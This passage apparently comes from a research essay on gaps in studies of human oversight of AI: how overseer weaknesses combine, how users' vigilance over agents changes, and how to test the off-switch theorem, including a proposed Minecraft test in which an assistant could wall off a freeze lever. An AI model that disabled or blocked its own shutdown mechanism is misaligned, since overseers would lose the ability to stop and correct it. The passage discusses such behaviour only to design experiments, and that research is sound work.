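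Even if each weakness were measured separately, their combined effect might not equal the sum of their individual effects. Suppose an overseer pays attention to one request in five and recognizes half of the dangerous ones she attends to, so she catches 10% of all dangerous requests. Making her fully attentive would raise this to 50%, and making the danger obvious would raise it to 20%. Separate studies of the two remedies would suggest a combined gain of 50 percentage points, but using both would raise the rate to 100%, a gain of 90 points. Other combinations can do worse than separate studies suggest, as in Emmons and colleagues' example of a noisy person who chooses worse when she knows more. To find out which happens, an experiment would have to vary time pressure, the amount of information and the persuasiveness of the AI together, with a separate group for every combination.

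Another problem is that simulated people err only in ways their designers thought of. Laidlaw and colleagues could test how much this matters by letting real players try all eight of their assistants. They could also drop the blueprint and have each player design her own house, hand in the drawing before the game, and say afterwards whether she still wanted that house. The drawings would record players' goals independently of how they play, and the answers would show how often those goals change.

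People also supervise an assistant differently as they get used to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. A one-day study can't show whether such users have become careless or have learned which actions need checking. A longer study could. People would supervise an agent for several weeks in a sealed test environment where it can't do real damage. Halfway through, the researchers would secretly make the agent more dangerous and measure whether, and how fast, people's vigilance recovered.

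The last gap is that developers do not train today's language models to solve assistance games, so how these models respond to shutdown neither confirms nor refutes the off-switch theorem. Many of the tests are also artificial. In Davaripour's *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), the model only picks between two written answers, and nothing is switched off. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how developers could train a chatbot in an assistance game, with one language model playing the user and another checking whether the user's hidden task was done, but the simulated user would again behave as its designers expect.

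A more direct test could start from the Minecraft game. Researchers could add a lever that freezes the assistant and allow the assistant to wall it off. They could give some players a faulty blueprint to control how often people pull the lever by mistake. The theorem predicts that an assistant with a correct model of the human will leave the lever within reach while such mistakes are rare enough, and will have no reason to leave it there once they are common. If a trained assistant walled off the lever when mistakes were rare, the fault would lie in either its training or its model of the human. Repeating the test with the true error rate built into that model would show which.
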